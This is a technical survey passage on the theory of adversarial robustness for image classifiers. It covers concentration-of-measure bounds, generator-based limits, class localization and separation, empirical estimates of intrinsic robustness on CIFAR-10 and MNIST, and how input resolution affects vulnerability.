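The family also includes every distribution with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. Each pixel value may have its own distribution, of any shape. Suppose a classifier of 3,072 independent pixel values has a 1% error rate. An inequality due to Talagrand implies that an attacker who may change 169 of the values can cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. This result doesn't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and so aren't independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues cover more distributions, but theorems built on an exact isoperimetric inequality give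 better constants for the particular spaces they treat.

Dohmatob (2019) extended this line of work to distributions on curved spaces (manifolds) and used the results to study the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that his analysis, like that of Mahloujifar and colleagues, uses the error-region definition, so it too supports only the conditional claim.

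### Images made by a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the Gaussian argument to more realistic data by using an image generator, which can turn random noise into something that resembles a photograph. Their generator g takes a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and returns an image g(z). They assume that natural images have the same distribution as the generator's output, and that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version of the smoothness assumption, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

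Any classifier of the images also divides up the latent space, since each z has the label of its image. Half-spaces expand least in Gaussian space, so most latent vectors lie a short step from one whose image has a different label. Smoothness turns the short step into a small change of the image. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label a perturbation of length η can change is at least

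1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L, this is about 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. If they are scaled so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, about √d, then for L = 1 the perturbation is 20% of the length of a typical image when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The number of pixels doesn't affect this comparison, so a million-pixel image generated from 100 latent numbers counts as 100-dimensional. The result is weaker for generators that stretch distances more. With d = 10,000 and L = 50, the perturbation 2L is as long as a typical image.

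The limit on robustness gets tighter as the number of classes grows. By a formula in the proof, the average latent distance to another label is at most 0.80 for two equally likely classes, 0.47 for ten and 0.28 for a thousand, whatever the classifier. A classifier comes closest to these limits if its boundaries are flat in latent space, but it can fall far below them. Fawzi and colleagues describe a classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard with squares of side 1. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of latent vectors lie within 0.05 of a different square, whereas only about 4% lie within 0.05 of a single flat boundary through the centre.

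These perturbed images are themselves outputs of the generator, but a real attacker can also add patterns that no generator would produce. Fawzi and colleagues show that any classifier can be modified to limit the advantage this gives. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and labels that image instead. The smallest unrestricted perturbation that fools it is then at least half as long as the smallest one that stays among generated images. This follows from the triangle inequality. If x′ is a perturbed version of a generated image x, the generated image nearest to x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so it is at most twice as far from x as x′ is.

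The same approach partly explains why one perturbation often fools several networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and the first gives no label to more than a share ½ − δ. For each label, the images to which neither classifier gives that label then make up at least half of the distribution, so most of the remaining images lie near this set. For all but a share √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)) + 2δ of images, a single perturbation of length η changes both classifiers' answers. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, such a perturbation of length 2L exists for about 73% of images. The theorem proves that these perturbations exist, but not that one an attacker computes against one network will also work on another.

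### How far are real networks from the generator's limit?

Fawzi and colleagues evaluated their bound with DCGAN, an early generator with d = 100, trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They recorded the perturbation size, as a percentage of the average image length, that was enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-10, the bound limited this size to at most 10% for any classifier. The size was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, the limit was 36%, and the networks' values were between 0.4% and 1.4%.

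On CIFAR-10, perturbations 50 to 500 times smaller than the theorem guarantees were enough to fool the networks. A tenth of an image's length is also a large perturbation. An image with every pixel value at 0.5 has length 27.7, and a tenth of this is more than five times the usual ℓ2 radius. Most of the gap comes from two sources. One is the attacker's freedom to leave the set of generated images. When the attacker had to stay among these images, the gap for the more robust networks narrowed to a factor of 12 to 17. The other is the theorem's translation of latent distances into image distances, where its bound loosens most. When Fawzi and colleagues measured distances in latent space, the gap was only a factor of about five, so the Gaussian bound is fairly close to the networks' actual robustness there. They suspect that their estimate of smoothness is too cautious, in which case the true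 limit is lower than 10%.

The figures describe the generator's images, which only approximate photographs. A further theorem bounds the average distance to a different label for real data, but this bound is larger by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of generated and real images. That is the average distance one would have to move generated images to make their distribution match the real one. If the generator is poor, this distance is large and the bound is too loose to be very informative.

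Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images, because such a generator would make people vulnerable too. With d = 100 there is no conflict, since the limit on robustness is still large. A generator can also avoid the conflict by making sudden jumps. To produce only the black and white images of the earlier example, it would have to turn two neighbouring latent vectors into images 55.4 apart, and the theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples for smaller perturbations. Generators that use a different function for each class can also make such jumps.

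| Theorem | What the data must satisfy | Which classifiers | Radius | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (Shafahi and colleagues) | Density at most U times the uniform density | Any, for each class given at most half of the cube | ℓ2 radius above about √(ln U/π) | Strong |
| Lévy families (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Concentration of measure | Any with a constant error rate | About 1/√n of the size of an input | Conditional |
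| Smooth generator (Fawzi and colleagues) | Images g(z) with Gaussian z and smooth g | Any in which no label covers more than half of the images | About 2L, for images of length √d | Strong |

### What does robustness require of the data?

The theorems that support the strong claim also apply to a perfect classifier, whose answers change only where the true label does. So if one of these theorems guarantees that 99% of horses are vulnerable at some radius, it also guarantees that 99% of horses lie within that radius of something that isn't a horse. The classes in such data are too close together for even a perfect classifier to be robust. But the adversarial examples that puzzle researchers still look like horses. Where perturbations of that size don't change the true label, the data must violate the theorems' assumptions.

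Pal and colleagues proved a precise version of this. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, with the data at least ε from its edge. If some classifier is robust at ℓ2 radius ε on all but a share δ of images, then at least one class is localized. This means that at least 1 − δ of the class's probability lies in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

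The proof rests on the fact that a high-dimensional region has nearly all of its volume close to its surface. Let A be the region labelled "horse", and let S be its safe part, the points at least ε from the edge of A. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of S gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, when one set is added to another in this way, the n-th root of the combined volume is at least the sum of the n-th roots of the two volumes. So

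vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + ε · vol(B)^(1/n),

where B is the ball of radius 1. Since A lies inside B, the volume of B is at least that of A. Replacing vol(B) with vol(A) and rearranging gives

vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A) ≤ e^(−nε) · vol(A).

If the classifier is robust on most horses, most horses lie in S.

For CIFAR-10, scaling the cube to fit inside a ball of radius 1 shrinks the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to about 0.018. The exponent nε is then about 55, so S has less than 10⁻²⁴ of the volume of A. A classifier can be robust at this radius only if nearly all the robustly classified images of at least one class lie in a region that small.

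The theorem is weaker when robustness is only partial. If K classes are equally common, each has at least 1 − Kδ of its probability in a tiny set. For a ten-class classifier with 75% robust accuracy, this bound is negative, so the theorem describes only one class. Robustness can also be trivial. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" gives 95% robust accuracy.

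The theorems of Pal and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues are compatible, although the papers' titles suggest opposite answers. Both use the fact that the safe part of any class region has a tiny volume. Shafahi and colleagues reason that if the density cap is moderate, this volume can't contain much of the class, so most images are vulnerable. Pal and colleagues start from the case where most images are safe and conclude that the density cap must be enormous, because most of the class is packed into that volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express this mathematically: for a localized class, the cap U grows exponentially with the dimension n, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous once this growth is fast enough for the chosen radius. The cube theorem therefore applies to any classifier, but only for data without such sharp density peaks.

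### Localized classes also have to be separate

Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same tiny region, making even ordinary accuracy impossible. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k needs a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ. It labels everything within ε of S_k as class k, except where the expanded sets overlap. The distance is 2ε because an attack can move two images from different classes by ε each, so that they meet in the middle.

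This proof uses the separation but not the small volume. In high dimension, however, large sets can't be far apart. By the isoperimetric inequality for the cube, two sets that each cover 1% of it are at most about 1.86 apart, in any number of dimensions. Two sets of equal size that are 10 apart can each cover at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ of the cube, even though 10 is less than half the typical distance between random points in 3,072 dimensions. Concentration of measure in the uniform distribution therefore forces well-separated classes to be localized, but such classes can still exist.

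Pal and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an example on the unit sphere. They put all of class 1 in a cap around a point P, within distance 0.1 measured along the surface. The density grows towards P as 1/sinⁿ⁻² of the distance, which exactly cancels the shrinking size of the rings around P. The distance of a random class-1 point from P is therefore uniform between 0 and 0.1, whereas a uniform distribution over the cap would, in high dimension, put almost all points near the rim. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. Because the density of class 1 is infinite at P, the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here.

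A flat cut along the rim of the cap separates the classes perfectly. An attacker with radius ε can move a class-1 point across the cut only if the point is within ε of the rim, which is true of a share ε/0.1 of the class. This share is 10% at ε = 0.01 and 100% at ε = 0.1, when the vulnerable class-1 points make up half of all the data if the classes are equally common. Almost all of class 2 lies near the equator relative to P and stays safe until ε is close to a quarter of the way around the sphere. For a given ε, the vulnerable share of class 1 does not grow with the number of dimensions.

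The example is stronger when both classes are localized. Suppose each class fills one hemisphere, its points' distances from the pole are uniformly distributed between 0 and π/2, and the classifier's decision boundary is the equator. Then 0.1/(π/2), or about 6%, of each class lies within 0.1 of the boundary. If the points were spread evenly over the hemispheres in 3,072 dimensions, more than 99.9999% of them would lie that close. The sphere, its dimension and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the data is distributed.

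Pal and colleagues built a classifier for more realistic data, in which the classes lie near different low-dimensional flat subspaces. It reconstructs an input from a few training images and returns the most common label among them. They proved that its answer can't change within a certain region around each input, which can extend much farther in some directions than in others. On MNIST, the classifier labelled about 97% of the unaltered digits correctly. In this case, knowing the data's structure led to a usable guarantee, but handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs. The general theorem about separate classes establishes only that a robust classifier exists and gives no method for learning it from examples.

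### Localization does not remove the conditional claim

Measure can concentrate even within a localized class, and a classifier that makes some errors on such a class is vulnerable. The dark images, for example, occupy less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the cube, and the rule based on average brightness is robust on more than 99.8% of them at radius 2. But within the class, the pixel values are independent and spread evenly, so the class is itself a slightly smaller cube. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the dark images, at least 99% of all dark images lie within about 1.7 of an error, wherever the errors are. The brightness rule is robust only because it mislabels fewer than one dark image in 10²⁴.

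Pal and colleagues object that people sometimes misread a badly written 5 as a 6 yet seem very robust to small perturbations, which suggests that the conditional theorems are too pessimistic about real data. Their framework allows for ambiguous images by treating the label as random, whereas the error-region definition requires one true label for every input. But their objection holds only if natural images, like the black and white images, are less concentrated than the dark ones.

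## Are real image datasets concentrated enough for the theorems to apply?

The theorems assume distributions with known properties, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, or even of handwritten digits. But samples are enough to test the claim that geometry forces any classifier with a given error rate to be vulnerable on most images, because one counterexample can refute it. The counterexample would be a region that contains as many images as a real classifier gets wrong but has few other images within ε of it.

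Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region of this kind for MNIST, whose digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. They used a half-space rather than a set containing 1% of the test digits, because each individual digit has almost no probability and a fresh sample would miss them all. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the digits vary most, then placed a flat cut across it so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond the cut. The half-space beyond the cut also contained 1% of the test digits, and the mean ℓ2 distance from the test digits to it was 6.59.

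An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. It made fewer errors than the half-space would, but the nearest one was on average five times closer. On the spheres, trained networks had come close to the geometric limit, whereas on MNIST the geometry allowed far more robustness than this network had. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues (2018) came much closer to the limit, with a mean distance of about 5.0 at an error rate of 1.4%, although the attacks used to measure that distance may have missed nearer errors.

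The difference arises because MNIST, unlike a sphere, varies mostly along about 100 directions. When Gilmer and colleagues placed a cut across a direction with little variation, the region beyond it contained 0.01% of the digits, yet the mean distance to it was 0.084. This region contains a hundredth as many digits as the other half-space and is almost 80 times closer. On MNIST, then, robustness depends heavily on where a classifier makes its errors, as well as on how many it makes.

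### Searching for the region that expands least

In their 2019 paper on measuring concentration, Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for estimating h(α, ε), the smallest expansion possible for an error rate of α.

A search over all possible sets would make every dataset look unconcentrated. A sample of photographs contains few pairs within 8/255 of each other, so the search could pick any 5% of the sample and find hardly any other images nearby. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore allowed only regions with simple shapes, and measured each region on images the search had not used. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, the results were much worse on new images than on the training images.

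For ℓ∞ attacks, each candidate error region is everything outside T boxes. The search first finds the training images in the densest areas, those whose 50th nearest neighbour is closest. It groups these images into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then widens every box by ε on all sides and treats everything outside the widened boxes as the error region. Images inside the original boxes are at least ε from every error, so only images outside them are vulnerable. The search repeats these steps with different shares of the images until it finds the region that has the required error rate and leaves the fewest images vulnerable. For ℓ2 attacks, the search builds the error region as a union of balls centred on training images, adding one ball at a time.

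Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the smallest expansion among such regions converges to the true h as the number of boxes, T, grows, if the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴. This supports their choice of shapes but is weak evidence that any particular estimate is accurate. They used 40 boxes for CIFAR-10, which makes T⁴ about 2.6 million, but the dataset has only 60,000 images. The search may also miss the best set of boxes.

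Apart from sampling error, any region the search finds gives an upper bound on h, so a poor search can only overestimate it. The estimates therefore put an upper limit on the vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable for a classifier with a given error rate. The table compares these limits with the vulnerability of trained classifiers of the time that had similar error rates.

| Dataset and radius | Trained classifier: ordinary error | Trained classifier: error under attack | Region found: ordinary error | Region found: error under attack |
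|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points, even though the region had a slightly higher ordinary error rate than the network. On MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network's robustness was near the intrinsic limit, but a better search soon overturned that conclusion.

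### Half-spaces bring the estimate close to its minimum

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, went back to flat cuts. They first extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian distributions that are stretched in some directions. For ℓ2 attacks, their result is

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. A half-space across that direction attains this value. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. A Gaussian distribution with a million dimensions is unconcentrated at radius ε if it varies by much more than ε in even one of them. With σ = 2, for instance, a region with a probability of 5% can have an expansion of only about 8% at ε = 0.5.

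For ℓ∞ attacks, the best cut also depends on how much an attacker gains by changing every pixel value. Suppose the errors are the brightest 5% of images. An attacker with radius 8/255 can raise an image's average pixel value by at most 0.031, however many pixels it has. If average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, the expansion covers only about 8% of images. Prescott and colleagues searched for directions like this, in which images vary a lot relative to the change an attacker can cause. They started with the dataset's principal components and raised their entries to various powers to generate more candidates.

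They tested their half-space search on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the true answer is known. For a region with a probability of 50% and an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the smallest possible expansion covers 84.13% of the distribution, and their estimate was 84.18%. Every region found by the earlier box search expanded to cover the whole distribution. For a region with a probability of 5%, the true value is about 26%. The half-space search again came close, while the box search gave 90%.

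On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space search found a region that contained 5.2% of the test images and whose expansion contained 6.3%. The box search had found a region of similar size whose expansion contained 18.1%. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the half-space search reduced the error under attack from 7.2% to 1.75%, so the apparent match between the trained network and the intrinsic limit had come from a weak search.

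These estimates leave little room for correction, because the expansion of a region can't be smaller than the region itself. For an error rate of about 5%, h must therefore lie between roughly 5% and 6.3%. Sampling error is also small despite the high dimension, because once the search has fixed a cut, checking it only requires counting the new images that lie beyond the cut or within ε of it. With about 30,000 test images, the sampling error is a small fraction of a percentage point.

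For these datasets and radii, the conditional claim is false in the form that would explain adversarial examples. A classifier can be wrong on 5% of CIFAR-10 images without having errors within 8/255 of most of the others. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these benchmarks. But their images have at most 3,072 pixel values, so the result does not settle whether the same is true of larger photographs.

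### Could concentration hide inside separate groups of images?

A dataset can look unconcentrated on this test even if large parts of it are highly concentrated. Suppose the images formed twenty equally large groups, far apart, each as concentrated as a high-dimensional sphere. A search for a region with 5% probability would select one whole group. Expanding that region would reach no other images, so the dataset would look completely unconcentrated. But a classifier that made errors on 5% of the images in every group would be vulnerable on almost every image. A small value of h therefore shows that some arrangement of errors leaves few other images vulnerable, but a real classifier's errors may be arranged differently.

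Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, examined each class separately. They modelled every class with its own generator, which is smooth with constant L, as in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, except for a small share δ of latent vectors. If a classifier has an error rate of at least α in every class, the share of images within ε of an error is at least

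Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) − δ,

where L is the largest value for any class. This result supports only the conditional claim, because the guarantee disappears when α is zero. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem also covered perfect classifiers, but it needed images from different classes to come from nearby latent vectors. A separate generator for each class removes that requirement. It also makes L smaller, since images vary less within a class than between classes. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated a value of about 27 for a single generator, which was too large for Fawzi and colleagues' theorem to guarantee anything below an ℓ2 radius of 3. For the separate digit generators that they list, the values were roughly between 8 and 10.

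The generator bound puts a ceiling on how robust classifiers can be, whereas the searches show how robust they could, in principle, at least be. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ceiling for images of ten ImageNet classes, made by the generator BigGAN and reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They assumed an error rate of 15% and compared the ceiling with the robustness of the better of two adversarially trained networks.

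| ℓ2 radius | Ceiling on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The ceiling barely falls below the 85% accuracy that the assumed error rate implies, while the networks lose most of their accuracy. The method for estimating L can only underestimate it, so any error makes the calculated ceiling too low and the gap between it and the networks' accuracy too small. But a high ceiling doesn't prove that any classifier can approach it, because the smoothness step in the proof may be too loose.

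Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an attack limited to perturbed images that the generator could produce. The networks were much more accurate under this attack than under the unrestricted one, and on the ImageNet classes their accuracy came closer to the ceiling. In principle, a modified classifier could be this accurate even against unrestricted attacks if it made the same mistakes as the network on generated images and classified all other inputs correctly.

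This experiment answers much of the objection about separate groups, because it uses the errors that trained networks make, wherever they occur. Most of those networks' vulnerability came from errors on inputs that the generator doesn't produce, which ordinary test error doesn't count and the conditional theorems don't predict. The answer is partial because the restricted attack is hard to carry out and probably missed some errors, and because the images came from a generator instead of a camera.

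### Would a real classifier make its errors there?

In the half-space searches, the classifier that matches the estimate for CIFAR-10 mislabels every image on one side of a hyperplane and labels all others correctly. Defining it requires the true labels, and both Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no learning method that can produce it.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) made this objection precise. It considered two classes that form two Gaussian clouds. For a small error rate, the region that expands least is the end of one cloud farthest from the other. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a real classifier would make most of its errors between the clouds instead. The function h does not depend on how classes are assigned to the images.

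Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error regions where the labels are disputed. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 60% of people label an image "cat", its official label, and 30% label it "dog", its uncertainty is 0.7. The uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. The average is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 and repeated the search, using unions of cubes for ℓ∞ attacks.

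The effect depends strongly on the error rate. At 5%, it is small, as the table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows.

| Search | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Cubes, any labels (Zhang and Evans) | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Cubes, disputed labels (Zhang and Evans) | 4.9% | 9.0% |

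At an error rate of 8%, the restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best network they considered had this error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%, so it failed on 34% of images under attack. Its ordinary errors account for 8 of these 34 percentage points. Concentration without regard to labels adds at most about 2, and requiring errors to fall on disputed images adds at most about 8 more. The remaining roughly 16 points, almost half of the total, need another explanation.

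Zhang and Evans's method doesn't establish that 82% is the maximum robustness one can hope for at this error rate, although they describe it that way. Like the earlier searches, theirs finds a good region without proving that no better one exists, and a better choice of shapes had already reduced one estimate from 18.1% to 6.3%. They also took the threshold of 0.17 from existing networks, so their limit applies to classifiers whose errors resemble today's and partly reflects how networks learn.

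Their abstention test also suggests that disputed images are a minor cause. They let an adversarially trained classifier skip the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every skipped image. So the classifier failed on nearly all of the skipped images, but about 40% of the remaining ones were still vulnerable.

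### How far apart are the classes?

The searches assume that a perturbation within the radius doesn't change an image's true label. If images of horses and trucks were within 8/255 of each other, even a perfect classifier would fail under the corrupted-instance definition. This possibility concerns the strong claim, and testing it requires a separate measurement of the distance between images of different classes.

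Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, or about 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. Both are far above 16 steps, the largest distance at which changing each image by up to 8/255 could make the two coincide. In SVHN, the smallest distance was about 24 steps after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 were removed. Classes in a subset of ImageNet were also well separated, apart from a few such images.

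Like Pal and colleagues' theorem on separate classes, a theorem by Yang and colleagues guarantees that a robust classifier exists. If classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class classifies every image correctly and is robust up to radius r. The distances measured in CIFAR-10 would make r about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. If those distances held for the whole distribution, the strong claim would be false at 8/255.

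But distances in a sample are weak evidence about the distribution. Suppose we had 50,000 images of random noise with 3,072 pixel values each, labelled by any rule. Every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one pixel value, so the noise would look even better separated than CIFAR-10. Yet the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that if two classes divide the cube evenly, more than 98% of the images in each are vulnerable at an ℓ2 radius of 1. In high dimension, samples are far apart even when the classes touch. Yang and colleagues recognise that their theorem needs the full range of possible images in each class and that they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared between the training and test images, but none would appear in the random noise either.

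Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used distances between images from different classes to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could have under attack. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same input, and a classifier can be right about at most one of them. They paired as many such images as possible, using each image only once. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the share of images that have a partner. For example, if 400 of 2,000 images in each class can be paired, every classifier gets at least 10% of images wrong under attack. The bound holds even for a classifier that makes no errors on unattacked images, so it also tests the strong claim.

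Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninformative. With ℓ2 attacks, the bound rose with the radius, but the error of adversarially trained networks rose faster. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working at radii above 1.5, even though reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would have taken a larger radius than on the other two datasets.

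A bound well above zero is evidence that attacks are unavoidable, but a bound of zero may only mean that the sample is too small, a weakness the separation measurements share. For example, two classes of 2,000 noise images would produce no pairs until the radius exceeded 10. The most reliable evidence against the strong claim on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from actual classifiers. The best of them withstands strong attacks at 8/255 on about three quarters of new test images.

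Researchers have continued to develop the transport approach. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit formulas and lower bounds for the lowest possible error under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers multiclass problems and measures of error other than the share of wrong labels. It also describes how algorithms from computational optimal transport can find both the optimal robust classifier and its error.

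Even if the classes are separate, a learner sees only examples of them and may not find a robust classifier. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the nearest example of its own class. A nearest-neighbour rule built from the training images would then misclassify it, although Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier would not. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for certain classes that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the number of examples needed depends on the dimension for robust accuracy but not for ordinary accuracy.

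## Do images become easier to attack as their resolution rises?

The searches for unconcentrated regions used images with at most 3,072 pixel values, but many classifiers work with far larger images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If high dimension causes vulnerability, larger versions of the same images should be easier to attack.

The answer depends on how the radius, the maximum allowed size of a perturbation, grows with the image. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.01, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.55 in a 32 × 32 colour image and 1.11 in a 64 × 64 one, though it is equally faint in both. A fixed ℓ2 radius therefore allows less change per pixel as images grow. Fixing the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, avoids this problem. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε in an image with n pixel values, the MSE is ε²/n. An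 ℓ∞ radius limits each pixel value separately, so it can stay the same as resolution rises.

### Enlarging images without adding detail

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of pixel count by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so a 28 × 28 digit becomes 56 × 56 for b = 2 and 112 × 112 for b = 4. The enlarged digit contains the same information as the original.

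They proved that enlarging the digits only rescales the best attainable robustness. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at ℓ2 radius ε on at least a share p of a class, then every classifier of digits enlarged by a factor of b in each dimension is vulnerable at radius bε on at least the same share. The converse also holds.

The proof builds a classifier for one size out of a classifier for the other. One can label a small digit by enlarging it and applying any large-digit classifier. Enlarging repeats each entry of a perturbation b² times, which multiplies its ℓ2 length by b. The combined classifier is vulnerable at ε, as every small-digit classifier is, so the large-digit classifier inside it must be vulnerable at bε. For the converse, one can label a large digit by averaging each block and applying any small-digit classifier. Averaging never increases the MSE, so a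 perturbation of length bε shrinks to a length of at most ε. The limit on robustness, measured in MSE, is therefore the same at every size.

The averaging half of the proof doesn't need the pixels in a block to be identical, so it also covers real photographs whose small versions are block averages of the large ones. Any classifier of the small photographs can also classify the large ones by averaging them first, with the same ordinary accuracy and at least the same robustness at equal MSE. The argument also works for the ℓ∞ norm and for error regions. In a collection of large photographs whose 32 × 32 averages are distributed like CIFAR-10, those whose averages fall in the region that Prescott and colleagues found make up 5.2%, and their expansion at 8/255 contains at most 6.3%, the figure for CIFAR-10 itself. If the radius per pixel stays the same, higher resolution can't increase the vulnerability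 that geometry makes unavoidable.

Ordinary networks nevertheless became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to training, because some classifier of the large digits is as robust as the best one for the small digits. The ℓ2 radius that adversarially trained networks withstood roughly doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and again to 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. But the doubling is weak evidence for this, because a network that averages each block of pixels before classifying would show the same doubling even if it were far from the limit.

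Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with photographs of nearly equal dimension. A 56 × 56 digit has 3,136 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, so dimension can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it partly to neighbouring pixels being less alike in photographs than in digits, which spreads the CIFAR-10 classes out more and lowers their maximum density. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because recognising animals and vehicles is also harder than reading digits.

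### Why do larger inputs make ordinary networks more sensitive?

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause in the classifier instead of the data. When a small perturbation changes a pixel value, it changes the network's loss by approximately the size of that change times the slope of the loss with respect to that value. The total change in loss is approximately the sum of these products over all pixel values, and the slopes together form the gradient. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each value by up to ε, chooses the sign of each change so that every product increases the loss. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

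Before training a unit that computes a weighted sum of d inputs, programmers usually draw its weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the typical output the same size for any d. The absolute values of the weights then average about 0.8/√d and sum to about 0.8√d. If the inputs and output both have a typical size of 1, an attack with ε = 0.03 changes the output by about 1.3 when d = 3,072 and by about 9.3 when d = 150,528. A perturbation with random signs changes it by only about 0.03 in either case, because most of the terms cancel.

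Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with standard random weights. The arrangement of the layers makes almost no difference, because extra connections create more paths from input to output but the standard weights make each path correspondingly weaker.

For ℓ2 attacks, the theorem implies that a perturbation of fixed length has about the same effect at every image size. The MSE needed for a given effect would therefore fall as 1/n. For example, if an attacker needs an ℓ2 length of 1 for both a 64 × 64 image and a 128 × 128 image, the MSE required for the larger image is a quarter of that for the smaller one.

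Training could in principle remove this sensitivity. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute slopes on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Attacks that changed pixel values by at most 0.08% of their range succeeded more often on larger images, while accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

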